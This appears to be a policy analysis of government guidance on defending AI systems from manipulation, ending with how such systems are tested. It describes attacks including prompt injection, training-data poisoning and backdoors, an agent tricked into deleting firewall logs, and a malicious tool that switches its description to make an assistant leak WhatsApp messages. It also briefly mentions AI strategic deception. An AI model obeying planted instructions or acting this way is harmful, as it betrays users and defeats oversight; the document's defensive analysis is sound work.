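US law requires the NSA to advise defenders on how to prepare for attempts to manipulate their AI, but it contains little about how the agency should write that advice. Governments draft such guidance in three ways: NIST publishes drafts for comment, security agencies from several countries write joint information sheets, and standards bodies turn government codes into formal standards.

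### What Congress ordered

The 2024 statute, archived online in AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, requires the AI Security Center to develop guidance against counter-AI and to promote secure use of AI among the managers of national security systems and the companies that supply the armed forces. It sets no deadline for the guidance and doesn't specify whom the centre should consult.

Congress gave the NSA 90 days to set up the centre, which had already existed since September 2023 (NSA, 2024). In practice, the statute set some of the centre's duties and protected it from early closure. The NSA's director cannot close it until late December 2027, three years after enactment, and must send Congress's intelligence committees the reasons at least six months beforehand.

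On 18 December 2025, Congress gave the centre a third job: writing guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). The director must identify weaknesses that expose advanced AI to theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state that gained access to them. The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies that volunteer, and may provide computing power for the work.

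The director must "publish" this guidance but may do so at a classified level and choose which agencies, researchers and companies receive it. The NSA could therefore comply without releasing anything to the public. A stricter bill with similar aims, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have required a report to Congress within six months and a final one within a year, including an unclassified version for industry, according to MeriTalk. Section 6601 contains neither deadline.

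Congress also dropped a provision that would have let outsiders check some of the centre's advice by experiment. The U.S. Senate's 2024 bill, the source of the statute's definition of counter-AI, would have required the centre to run a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could study commercial models with the makers' consent. The NSA could have limited what the researchers published only where necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

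Senator Warner's July 2026 bill would restore the test-bed and open it to operators of critical infrastructure, who could test new models on their own systems before public release. It would also require developers to give the centre access to any "frontier" model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to give access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the developer "having obtained" the NSA's voluntary security guidance. The developer would apparently have to obtain the guidance but wouldn't have to follow it. The drafting needs more work because the test-bed would rely partly on resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

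### NIST's public drafts

NIST wrote AI 100-2, its guide to adversarial machine learning, largely in public. The guide is a taxonomy that names and classifies attacks and defences.

NIST (2019) issued a first draft of its guidance in October 2019 and took comments until the end of January 2020, but never finished it. In March 2023, Oprea and Vassilev (2023), from Northeastern University and NIST, replaced it with a new draft. They asked the public to comment by 30 September on the latest attacks, the defences most likely to last, trends in AI, and terms that needed standardising.

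Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the first final edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in January 2024. Its two new authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, worked for Robust Intelligence, a company that sold security products for AI. The revised edition of March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) added one author each from the American and British government institutes that test advanced models. By then, Fordyce and Anderson worked for Cisco, which had bought Robust Intelligence.

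People who sell protection have an interest in making threats look serious and defences look effective. The guide doesn't make defences look effective. When the first edition appeared, NIST warned that no foolproof defence existed, and Vassilev said that anyone who claimed to have solved the theoretical problems was "selling snake oil".

The 2025 edition updated and reorganised the material on generative AI and added an index of attacks, according to a NIST bulletin. Each attack has a number. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015. It appears under three headings because an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its output or steal data. The numbers should help readers track attacks, because the names keep changing. The 2024 edition had a category called "abuse" for attacks that plant false information in a source the AI reads. The 2025 index has no such category,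 and its new "misuse" heading covers direct but not indirect prompt injection.

Vassilev and colleagues based the guide on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. Its text runs to about 60 pages, with roughly 45 more of references, so readers who doubt a claim about a defence can look up the experiments. Elham Tabassi, then NIST's chief AI adviser, told GovCIO Media & Research that the guide describes the limits of many defences. The guide doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how each organisation uses the AI.

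The weakness of NIST's guide is that it is slow to appear. The first final edition came out more than four years after the 2019 draft. The 2025 edition covers the security of AI agents in less than a page, although agents were about to become one of the main targets. NIST planned to update the guide every year, but Warner's bill still cited the 2025 edition 16 months after its release, which suggests that the next edition was late.

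### Joint information sheets

Security agencies can publish sooner if they skip the public draft. For a joint information sheet, one or two agencies lead the writing, and others contribute and add their names and seals. The agencies reveal little about the drafting, such as who objected to what.

The first major guidance document on AI security was *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, led by CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They published it on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after an international AI summit in Britain. In all, 23 agencies from 18 countries co-signed it, including agencies from Chile, Nigeria and South Korea. The acknowledgements list 17 outside organisations, of which 11 are companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir, and six are universities and research institutes.

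The general public could respond only after the guidelines were published. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W welcomed feedback on how organisations had used them and promised regular reviews.

Later sheets had fewer signatories and narrower subjects. In April 2024 the NSA's centre led its first sheet, on deploying AI built by others, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The centre also announced a series on other topics, including data security, testing and incident response. The data-security sheet arrived 13 months later, so even narrower sheets with fewer signatories can be slow to appear. NSA (2025) does not list Canada's agency among those "co-sealing" it. An NSA catalogue lists further sheets on AI in industrial control systems, in December 2025,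 and on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software, in May 2026.

The Five Eyes agencies also published a guide to AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates risks with invented scenarios, such as a purchasing agent with so much access that an intruder can use it to approve payments. These scenarios explain the risks well, but they aren't evidence that anyone has carried out such attacks. The guide also gives no source for its statement that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, though the agencies could easily have cited good research on this.

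The guide's list of further information has 31 items, none of them research papers, and 20 come from the agencies that wrote the guide. The 2023 guidelines were only a little better, with two or three of their 15 notes leading to research. Their reading list recommends NIST's abandoned 2019 draft, which NIST had replaced eight months earlier, and describes it with a sentence copied from the entry for a different document. The mistake is harmless, but one of the 23 agencies behind the text should probably have caught it.

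Both documents also disclaim liability for losses, which is normal for free government advice but gives readers another reason to want to see the evidence. CISA (2026) invited comments on the agents guide through an anonymous survey after publication, so those comments can improve only later editions.

### From a British code to a European standard

A standard sets out requirements that a buyer can demand and an auditor can check. In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed writing a voluntary code of practice for AI security and then turning it into an international standard.

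DSIT took comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses. The UK government then published an answer to the feedback on each question. In its response, the trade association techUK argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations instead of detailed requirements. It also asked when a voluntary code might become mandatory. An earlier British code, on the security of internet-connected consumer products, had become law after too few companies followed it.

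The government had intended to send the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) in September 2024, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*. It wrote the code with the NCSC and published the finished version on 31 January 2025. DSIT (2025) promised to revise the code to match whatever standard ETSI produced.

In April 2025, ETSI first turned the code into a technical specification, a less formal kind of standard (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). A draft European Standard followed in September. National standards bodies then reviewed the draft, and the Slovenian record of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows a public enquiry that closed on 30 November. The national bodies voted to approve it, and the final version, EN 304 223, came out in December 2025. ETSI (2026)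 announced it the following month. The whole process took 19 months.

The ETSI standard is about 16 pages long and does not cover academics who build AI only for research and won't deploy it. It sets requirements for organisations with little explanation of why they should work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the UK code and the 2023 joint guidelines. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 guidelines and the NSA's 2024 sheet. The 2026 agents guide recommends the UK code, its implementation guide and the ETSI standard.

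These four documents give the same advice, probably in part because later drafters copied an earlier judgement instead of reaching it independently. Four documents that rely on each other provide much less evidence than four separate investigations would. Copying doesn't make the advice wrong, though, and common wording makes it easier for companies to follow.

### Secret reports, research and company comments

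Drafters need to know which attacks are possible, which ones people actually carry out, and which defences an organisation can afford, and they use different sources to answer these questions.

Published research mostly answers the first question. Intelligence can answer the second, and the NSA promotes its centre's work as "Intel-Driven" and based on insight into threats. An agency that reads a foreign military's messages may learn of an attack years before any researcher does. But it can rarely show the public how it knows, and secrecy hides mistakes. The September 2026 report on distillation contained some impossible dates, which outsiders could spot only because the models' release dates were public. Outsiders can't check a claim about an unnamed group's methods in the same way.

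The NSA also restricts some of its security guidance to holders of a military access card. The restricted documents it names on its website cover subjects other than AI, such as satellite communications and cloud storage, but section 6601 expressly allows the same restriction for AI guidance.

Companies know which attacks hit their products and what a defence costs to run. They may also favour advice they already follow or that smaller competitors can't afford. The UK's written response to comments offers some protection against this, because other companies can see which arguments succeeded. The 2023 joint guidelines list their contributors but not what each proposed.

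### How MITRE ATLAS records an attack

Defenders also share a public catalogue of attacks called ATLAS, which the 2023 guidelines and the 2026 agents guide both recommend. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS and modelled its structure on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods.

ATLAS divides an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as gaining access to a model. A technique is a way to achieve such a goal, such as poisoning the training data. Each technique has an identifying number, a description, and links to related defences and case studies. A case study breaks one event into steps and assigns each step a tactic and a technique.

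One ATLAS case study covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. The attackers were ordinary users who sent it racist messages through the public product, and it began to write similar ones. In ATLAS, using the public product counts as access to the model, the messages as poisoning, and the result as damage to the model's integrity. A defender whose system also learns from its users can look up these techniques and the countermeasures suggested for them.

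A technique can be listed in ATLAS even if no criminal or foreign state has used it. The catalogue separates incidents, in which somebody attacked a real system, from exercises, in which researchers or hired testers attacked one to find its weaknesses. It also grades a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

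A single incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade doesn't measure how common an attack is. ATLAS can include only reported events, and a military probably wouldn't disclose that an enemy's paint had made its drone classifier fail. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that an attack is rare in war.

### Who has to follow the guidance

Most of these texts are not binding by themselves. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their guide has no force of law and doesn't create a legal defence. A 2022 presidential memorandum allows the NSA to issue binding directives for national security systems, but the agency published its 2025 advice on data security as an information sheet and only "encouraged" military organisations and their suppliers to adopt it.

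Voluntary advice becomes binding when a contract or a law refers to it. For example, NIST can't make companies follow SP 800-171, its rules for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers, but a standard clause in US defence contracts does. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act moves towards this for AI by ordering the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it through procurement rules. A supplier has to comply once its contract contains such a clause. Until then, it can still treat the NSA's advice as optional.

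Warner's bill would give NIST's guide some legal effect too. The bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability includes the attacks described in the guide's 2025 edition "or successor publication", so NIST would be able to widen or narrow a definition in federal law by revising the guide. That would make the comment period much more important.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027. The act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such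 as a targeting system.

Meeting the ETSI standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with Article 15. Under EU law, a product that meets certain standards is presumed to satisfy the parts of the law those standards cover. The ETSI standard doesn't appear to be one of them, because its Estonian catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation behind it. Other European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act. Buyers can still require the ETSI standard in a contract.

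Guidance can also matter in court even if it isn't binding. A company whose AI agent leaks customers' files may have to explain why it ignored advice from six security agencies. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects organisations to face growing pressure to comply and advises them to keep records of how they reduce their risks. The advice seems sensible, although law firms earn money from such work.

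### Speed against evidence

The table compares the three methods, using the best-documented case of each.

| | NIST's guide | 2023 joint guidelines | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 10 months from the 2023 draft, over 4 years from the 2019 one | not public | 19 months |
| Who could comment before publication | anyone | invited organisations | anyone on the code, then national standards bodies and their publics |
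| Evidence that readers can check | about 45 pages of references | 15 notes, few of them to research | answers to comments, and references mostly to other guidance |

Joint sheets are the best way to warn people about an attack that is already under way, because their drafters can work from secret reports and don't have to wait seven months for comments. A long consultation may produce a better-written warning, but the attackers may have moved on by the time it arrives. NIST can use the faster process too. In October 2026, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing practices for handling misbehaving agents, less than three months after the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute.

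The case for speed is much weaker when agencies recommend a defence. Organisations may spend years and a lot of money installing one, and many defences that looked good at first have failed against adaptive attacks. Defenders making these decisions need the kind of references that NIST provides. The ETSI standard is the easiest of the three to put into a contract, but an audit can confirm only that a company met its requirements, not that meeting them will stop an attacker.

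The agencies could make their joint sheets much easier to check without delaying publication. They could put NIST's index number beside each attack so readers could find the research behind it. They could also use ATLAS's grades to show whether they have seen an enemy use the attack, testers have carried it out, or research suggests it is possible. An agency can usually reveal that much without exposing a source, and a defender with money for only one new safeguard would know which threat to deal with first.

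## What the guidance tells defenders to do

The NSA and its allies have published advice on deploying AI, protecting its data, running AI agents, connecting models to other software and controlling the cost of using a model. Much of this advice overlaps, and one example can show how well each measure works.

Suppose a defence contractor that repairs military helicopters wants a model to sort mechanics' reports into "ground the aircraft", "repair soon" and "routine". It downloads a published language model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 of its own old reports and 20,000 from public websites, and runs it on its own servers. The NSA wrote its 2024 deployment sheet partly for companies like this one, which run AI that somebody else built.

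Suppose an enemy wants the model to label cracked rotor blades "routine". The enemy could break into the company's network and alter the old reports or the model. Without breaking in, the enemy could post false reports on the public websites, publish a backdoored copy of the model for the company to download, or insert an instruction into a new report.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The signer computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

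NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises owners to hash every release of a model and store the hashes securely. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), co-written with five other agencies, extends this advice to training data. It says that whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and that the owner should verify the database before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

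If an intruder rewrites some of the contractor's old reports overnight, the hash check will fail in the morning. Hashes also defeat the expired-domain attack on public picture collections, because anyone who downloads a picture can discard it if its hash doesn't match the curator's hash of the original.

But a matching hash shows only that data has not changed since someone hashed it, not that the data was clean at the time. If the enemy posts false reports in March and the contractor collects and hashes them in April, the reports will pass every later check. A signature has the same limit. The publisher of a backdoored model can validly sign it, so the contractor has to check who signed it as well as whether the signature is valid.

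Data collected straight from the web has no trusted original to compare it with, so the NSA and its co-authors suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would hardly help the contractor, because a report of a particular fault usually appears only once. The agencies advise organisations not to use web data for now if they can't check it properly.

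### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. One way to build it is to put a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link.

The record is most useful after an attack. If the contractor learns that one website hosted false reports, it can find the 300 it took from there, remove them and retrain every model that used them. Without the record, it might have to discard all 20,000 public reports.

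Provenance doesn't show whether a source is honest or correct. The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a data set or model is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because a provider can honestly certify a model without knowing that somebody poisoned it. The agencies describe filtering bad data out of web-scale collections as "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method. But they ask providers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would give the buyer more information than a certificate.

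### Access control and encryption

Few people should have access to a model's parameters, and the NSA's deployment sheet recommends that no one be able to reach them alone. It advises owners to encrypt the stored parameters and keep the keys in a separate tamper-resistant device. A thief who copies the encrypted file then can't use it. This protects the contractor from an enemy who wants white-box access. But the server has to decrypt the parameters to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server while it is running may still get them.

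The contractor should also examine the downloaded model in an isolated part of its network before using it. Some model files can carry ordinary program code that runs when somebody opens them. A scanner can often find this code, but detectors for backdoors in the model's parameters are still unreliable.

The agencies recommend that an AI system's output carry the same classification as its input. A fine-tuned model can memorise its training data, so the contractor should protect the model as carefully as the private reports, even though it started as a public download.

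The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise giving each AI agent a separate identity, the least access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task ends. Software should check the agent's permissions at every request instead of once at start-up.

One example in the guidance is an agent that installs security updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting logs that the insider could not have deleted directly. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. Access control fails here unless someone has already narrowed the agent's permissions.

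### Limits on queries and tokens

The NSA advises owners to make extraction harder by returning only the information a task needs and setting alerts for frequent or repetitive queries. The contractor's model, for example, could return a label without a score. An attacker can still locate a decision boundary from labels alone, as with the vehicle classifier, but needs more queries and so is more likely to set off an alert.

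Organisations that rent a model usually pay by the token, so an attacker can harm them just by making the model do extra work. In October 2026, Canada's cyber agency published guidance on this threat jointly with CISA and the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance describes two attacks. A denial-of-tokens attack uses up an organisation's allowance or trips its rate limit, which locks out legitimate users. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the bill, for example with a query that makes the model process its own output repeatedly.

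Finding a query that traps a model in a loop is counter-AI because the attacker has to learn how to manipulate the model, whereas flooding it with requests is ordinary denial of service.

Agents are especially exposed because they often reread earlier material at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that takes n steps reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

tokens in all. Ten steps use 110,000 tokens and 100 steps use 10.1 million. A planted instruction that keeps the agent going ten times as long therefore makes it read about 92 times as much. The bill may rise less steeply, because many providers charge less for cached tokens, which gHale (2026), in *How to Manage SI Tokens*, describes as input that the model reuses from earlier prompts. Stopping the agent after 20 steps would limit the total to 420,000 tokens.

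A cap on total spending protects the budget, but a denial-of-wallet attack can then shut down the service by reaching the cap. Separate limits for each user work better, because one abusive account can't use up everyone's share.

The guidance also divides work into three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response get reserved capacity, core business functions come next, and routine tasks such as drafting emails slow down first. The agencies acknowledge that reserving capacity costs more. The tiers make the organisation less likely to lose its defensive tools when it most needs them, though they don't stop an attack.

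The agencies recommend watching for sudden jumps in token use, which may also be a sign of data extraction. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an attacker can exhaust a system with legitimate but needlessly complex tasks, which can look much like ordinary heavy use.

Query limits also slow down anyone trying to copy a model. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, puts copying and denial of wallet in the same category and recommends rate limits and quotas. But someone copying a model through thousands of accounts can stay below the limit on each.

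The contractor runs its own model, so nobody can run up a bill for tokens. A flood of very long reports could still delay an urgent one, so the company needs people who can sort reports by hand. The October guidance likewise advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks.

### Input checks and anomaly detection

Ordinary software rejects malformed input, and the agencies want AI systems to do the same. In its sheet on the Model Context Protocol, the NSA asks developers to check every request to a tool for missing fields, unexpected values and excessive length. It also asks them to check the setting in which the tool will run. An attacker could send a calculation tool a valid sum but alter an accompanying parameter so that the tool opens a file.

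The contractor can reject a report with an impossible date or a part number that doesn't exist. The description is harder to check, because mechanics have to be able to write whatever they find. "The maker has confirmed that these marks are cosmetic, so treat as routine" might be useful information or a planted instruction. A filter can catch cruder attempts, but many injection filters have failed against adaptive attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are right to say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the common risks.

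For systems that use several tools, the NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a security review, because the output may contain instructions that the next model will follow.

For training data, the agencies recommend software that removes statistically unusual examples before training. This would have caught the twenty conspicuous points in the earlier attack on a network monitor. But poisoned reports may look ordinary. Suppose 250 of the contractor's 60,000 reports are poisoned, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the clean ones. Somebody then has to read almost 1,400 flagged reports to separate the 200 poisoned ones from the 1,195 clean ones, and 50 poisoned reports remain in the training data. Deleting every flagged report unread would be quicker, but it could remove the only examples of rare faults, which the model most needs to learn.

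The 2025 data sheet also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This works for the network monitor. With 1,000 benign examples instead of 100, the attacker's twenty points raise the alarm threshold from 5 to only about 5.1. But it is poor advice against backdoors, as experiments by Souly and colleagues showed later that year. The agencies limit the advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but they should revise it, because a few hundred were enough to plant a backdoor in that study.

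### Human approval of consequential actions

The five-country guidance on agents recommends human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would be damaging, such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker who manipulated the agent could also make it skip any approval step left to its discretion. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

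Approval can also go out of date, because many systems don't ask for it again when a connected tool changes. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool of their own. The malicious tool had a harmless description when the user installed it. After its second use, it switched to a description with hidden instructions, which led the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without asking.

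The NSA recommends signing messages between components, but that alone wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the malicious tool could have signed its own messages. A hash of the tool's description would have helped, because software could record it when the user approves the tool and request approval again if the description changes.

Approval does little to protect the contractor, because the label the enemy wants, "routine", doesn't lead to any action that needs approval. The company could have engineers reread a random sample of the reports labeled routine. Suppose the model labels 4,000 reports a month as routine and five of them describe cracked blades. A 2% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five. Over a year the chance rises to about 70%, but by then the model will have mislabeled sixty reports of cracked blades.

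A fixed rule in ordinary code would work better. It could send every report that mentions a crack or a rotor part to an engineer, whatever label the model assigns. The rule would take up engineers' time and miss reports with unexpected wording, but an attacker couldn't disable it by fooling the model.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. On that advice, the contractor shouldn't let an agent decide which helicopters may fly. Many organisations probably already use agents for riskier tasks, since the agencies begin the same document by noting that agents support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure.

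### Monitoring and rollback

The NSA advises operators to log a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set automatic alerts. For agents, the allied agencies recommend recording every tool call and permission change, and keeping the logs where the agent cannot alter them. They concede that the logs are long and repetitive, so important entries are hard to find.

Operators also have to distinguish attacks from drift, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate. The 2025 data sheet lists drift as one of three main areas of risk, alongside the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its co-authors say that slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack.

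The rule can flag innocent changes and miss real attacks. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt but innocent. A patient attacker could poison a model slowly, and a backdoor may not affect ordinary performance at all. The contractor would do better to track the outcome it fears most, by checking whether parts that failed in service had appeared in reports the model classified as routine.

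Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the system. The NSA recommends preparing to restore the "last known good state" automatically, and keeping backups that nobody can change. If an intruder alters the contractor's model on Tuesday, the company can restore Monday's version. But if the poisoned reports were in the original training data, every saved version of the fine-tuned model has the same fault. The company then has to remove those reports and retrain the model, which is much easier with good provenance records. Rollback also can't undo what people did based on the model's output, such as flying a helicopter with a cracked blade.

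### Is ordinary cybersecurity enough?

Most of these measures are versions of something that security teams already do. The table separates the familiar part from what machine learning adds.

| Measure | Ordinary cybersecurity | Added for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Verify software before installing it | Verify training data before each run |
| Provenance | List the components in a program | Trace a model to the data it learned from |
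| Access control | Limit permissions and encrypt files | Guard parameters as closely as the data behind them |
| Query limits | Cap requests from each user | Withhold scores and watch for probing |
| Input checks | Reject malformed fields | Look for planted instructions and suspicious training examples |
| Human approval | Require sign-off for payments and deletions | Let designers, not the agent, choose what needs approval |
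| Monitoring and rollback | Keep logs and backups | Watch for drift and retrain without suspect data |

Eight of the ten general practices in the 2025 data sheet, including encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments, would apply to a payroll database with little change. The other two are choosing reliable training data and using privacy techniques, such as training a model at several sites without pooling their data.

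This supports the view that ordinary security provides most of the protection. The NSA's 2024 sheet gives the reason: "Models are software". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that organisations should manage AI risks within their existing security programmes, because AI runs on the same computers and networks as other systems and faces many of the same threats. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy the contractor's model, change its training data and delete the logs without knowing anything about machine learning. Basic security also protects against attackers who are not targeting AI.

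The NSA's examples of security problems with the Model Context Protocol support the same conclusion. Four of the six are mainly familiar faults: unchecked parameters, confusion between tools with the same name, overly broad permissions, and a bug that let attackers run their own code. The other two, the WhatsApp attack and one in which a tool's output misleads the next model, depend on a model following instructions in text it should have treated only as data. The six are illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of problem is.

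The opposing argument is that some of the most important attacks use channels the defender opened on purpose. The contractor chose to collect public reports, and its model has to read new ones. Poisoned data or a planted instruction can arrive that way without anyone stealing a password or breaking an access rule. The firewall allows the download, the hashes match and the logs show normal use. The NSA accepts part of this argument. In its sheet on the Model Context Protocol, it calls traditional measures necessary but warns that they do not adequately address the new risks of AI agents.

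How much ordinary security helps in such cases depends on how a fooled model can do harm. If an email tricks an assistant into sending out files, limits on the assistant's permissions can prevent the damage. The contractor's model has almost no permissions to remove, and it can do serious harm just by writing "routine", which is part of its job. Leaving out the 20,000 public reports would remove one way to make it write "routine" wrongly, though the model might then handle rare faults less well. A backdoor in the downloaded model or an instruction in a future report could still cause the same error, so engineers should keep reading every report about a part whose failure could bring down a helicopter.

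## How systems are tested against counter-AI

The helicopter contractor could follow all this advice and still not know whether its model would label a cracked blade "routine". To find out, someone has to test the system by attacking it as an enemy would.

### Starting from the mission

In his 2022 briefing, Bastian, then at the Army Cyber Institute, called such a test a counter-AI assessment. The testers first ask the system's users what it is for and what an enemy would gain by fooling it. They work out what access the enemy could get, choose attacks that are plausible with that access, and measure how much worse the system performs. Then they recommend defences.

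Testers who know the mission know what to measure. If the contractor's model reads 5,000 reports a month and five describe cracked blades, an attack that hides all five lowers its overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so a tester who checked only that figure would pass the model.

Bastian noted that counter-AI isn't a strong concern for every system. Some systems that do need assessment are difficult to test. Testers may have to simulate scenes if an enemy would attack through a system's cameras. Commercial suppliers may also not cooperate.

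### Face matching and propaganda tracking

One of Bastian's examples was the face-matching experiment, in which attacks computed on a stand-in model also worked on a deployed model trained on separate data. The two models used different standard network designs, ResNet50 for the deployed model and DenseNet121 for the stand-in. The testers altered the photographs with the fast gradient sign method, and Bastian reported a "substantial impact on performance" across 100,000 pairs of images.

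He did not state how much the attack changed each photograph, which makes the result hard to interpret. It would be alarming if changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 had caused the loss, but much less so if the attack had needed 60, because anyone looking at the picture would notice a change that large.

He also gave no error bars. With 100,000 independent pairs, chance in the choice of photographs would shift a measured accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. The greater uncertainty comes from testing just one network of each design, because training involves chance and other networks of the same designs might behave differently. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, including Bastian, had already argued in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) that because training involves chance, researchers need statistical evidence instead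 of single examples. They were writing mainly about poisoning, but the point applies here too.

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) warns against relying only on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. This warning matters most when someone claims a defence works. In this test, the weak attack succeeded and revealed a vulnerability, but a stronger attack might have done more damage.

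Bastian also gave figures for the tool that helps officers follow propaganda and public sentiment. An enemy could mislead it by inserting spaces, deleting letters, substituting look-alike characters, or swapping words for others that fit the context. Integrity checks on the text, such as spell checking, reduced attacks by 74%, and adversarial training on altered text reduced them by 83%.

He did not give the success rate before the defences. If half the attacks had succeeded without defences, 13% would still succeed after the integrity checks and 8.5% after adversarial training. Using both defences might work little better than using one, since they could stop the same attacks.

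The percentages also depend on the enemy not changing methods. Suppose an enemy uses the four kinds of alteration equally often, and a spell checker corrects the three kinds that produce misspellings but not the fourth, swapped words. The checker stops 75% of the attacks until the enemy notices and uses only swapped words, after which it stops none. Bastian's slides don't describe any test against an enemy who adapts this way.

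### GARD's shared tools

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tried to improve such tests with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that worked against broad classes of attack, and more realistic tests. On its *GARD* page, DARPA calls common measures of robustness simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security.

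The GARD programme produced two main sets of free software, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Armory. Bruce Draper, then the programme's manager, explained in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that ART is for developers, while Armory is for people who test finished systems, including ones their organisation has bought. ART, which began outside GARD, collects published attacks and defences in one library. Bastian counted 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in it in 2022. Armory runs attacks in set scenarios, so another laboratory can repeat a test or change one condition.

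GARD's researchers also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches against object detectors, and a set of "test dummies" from Google, each representing a common approach to defence.

There is less public evidence on how well GARD's own defences work. In March 2024, as the programme was ending, DARPA official Matt Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He gave no scores. A state-of-the-art defence can still fail often. For example, the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison mislabelled 38% of pictures under attack.

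GARD's tests were also less realistic than a field trial. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that the programme's seventh evaluation pasted the attacker's patch into finished pictures of simulated street scenes. The paper instead places the patch in the simulated street before the software draws the picture, so weather and nearby objects affect how the patch looks. Pasting avoids some of these effects, so the evaluation may have made the attacks look more effective than they would be outdoors.

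### SABER's field exercises

A model's mistake may not matter if the system that uses the model still behaves correctly. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests the model and the system separately, using simulated pedestrians whose T-shirts are meant to make a self-driving car detect a stop sign. A model-level test records only what the car's detector reports, while a system-level test lets the car drive and checks whether a false detection makes it malfunction.

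DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems in the field. It covers ground vehicles and drones that American forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

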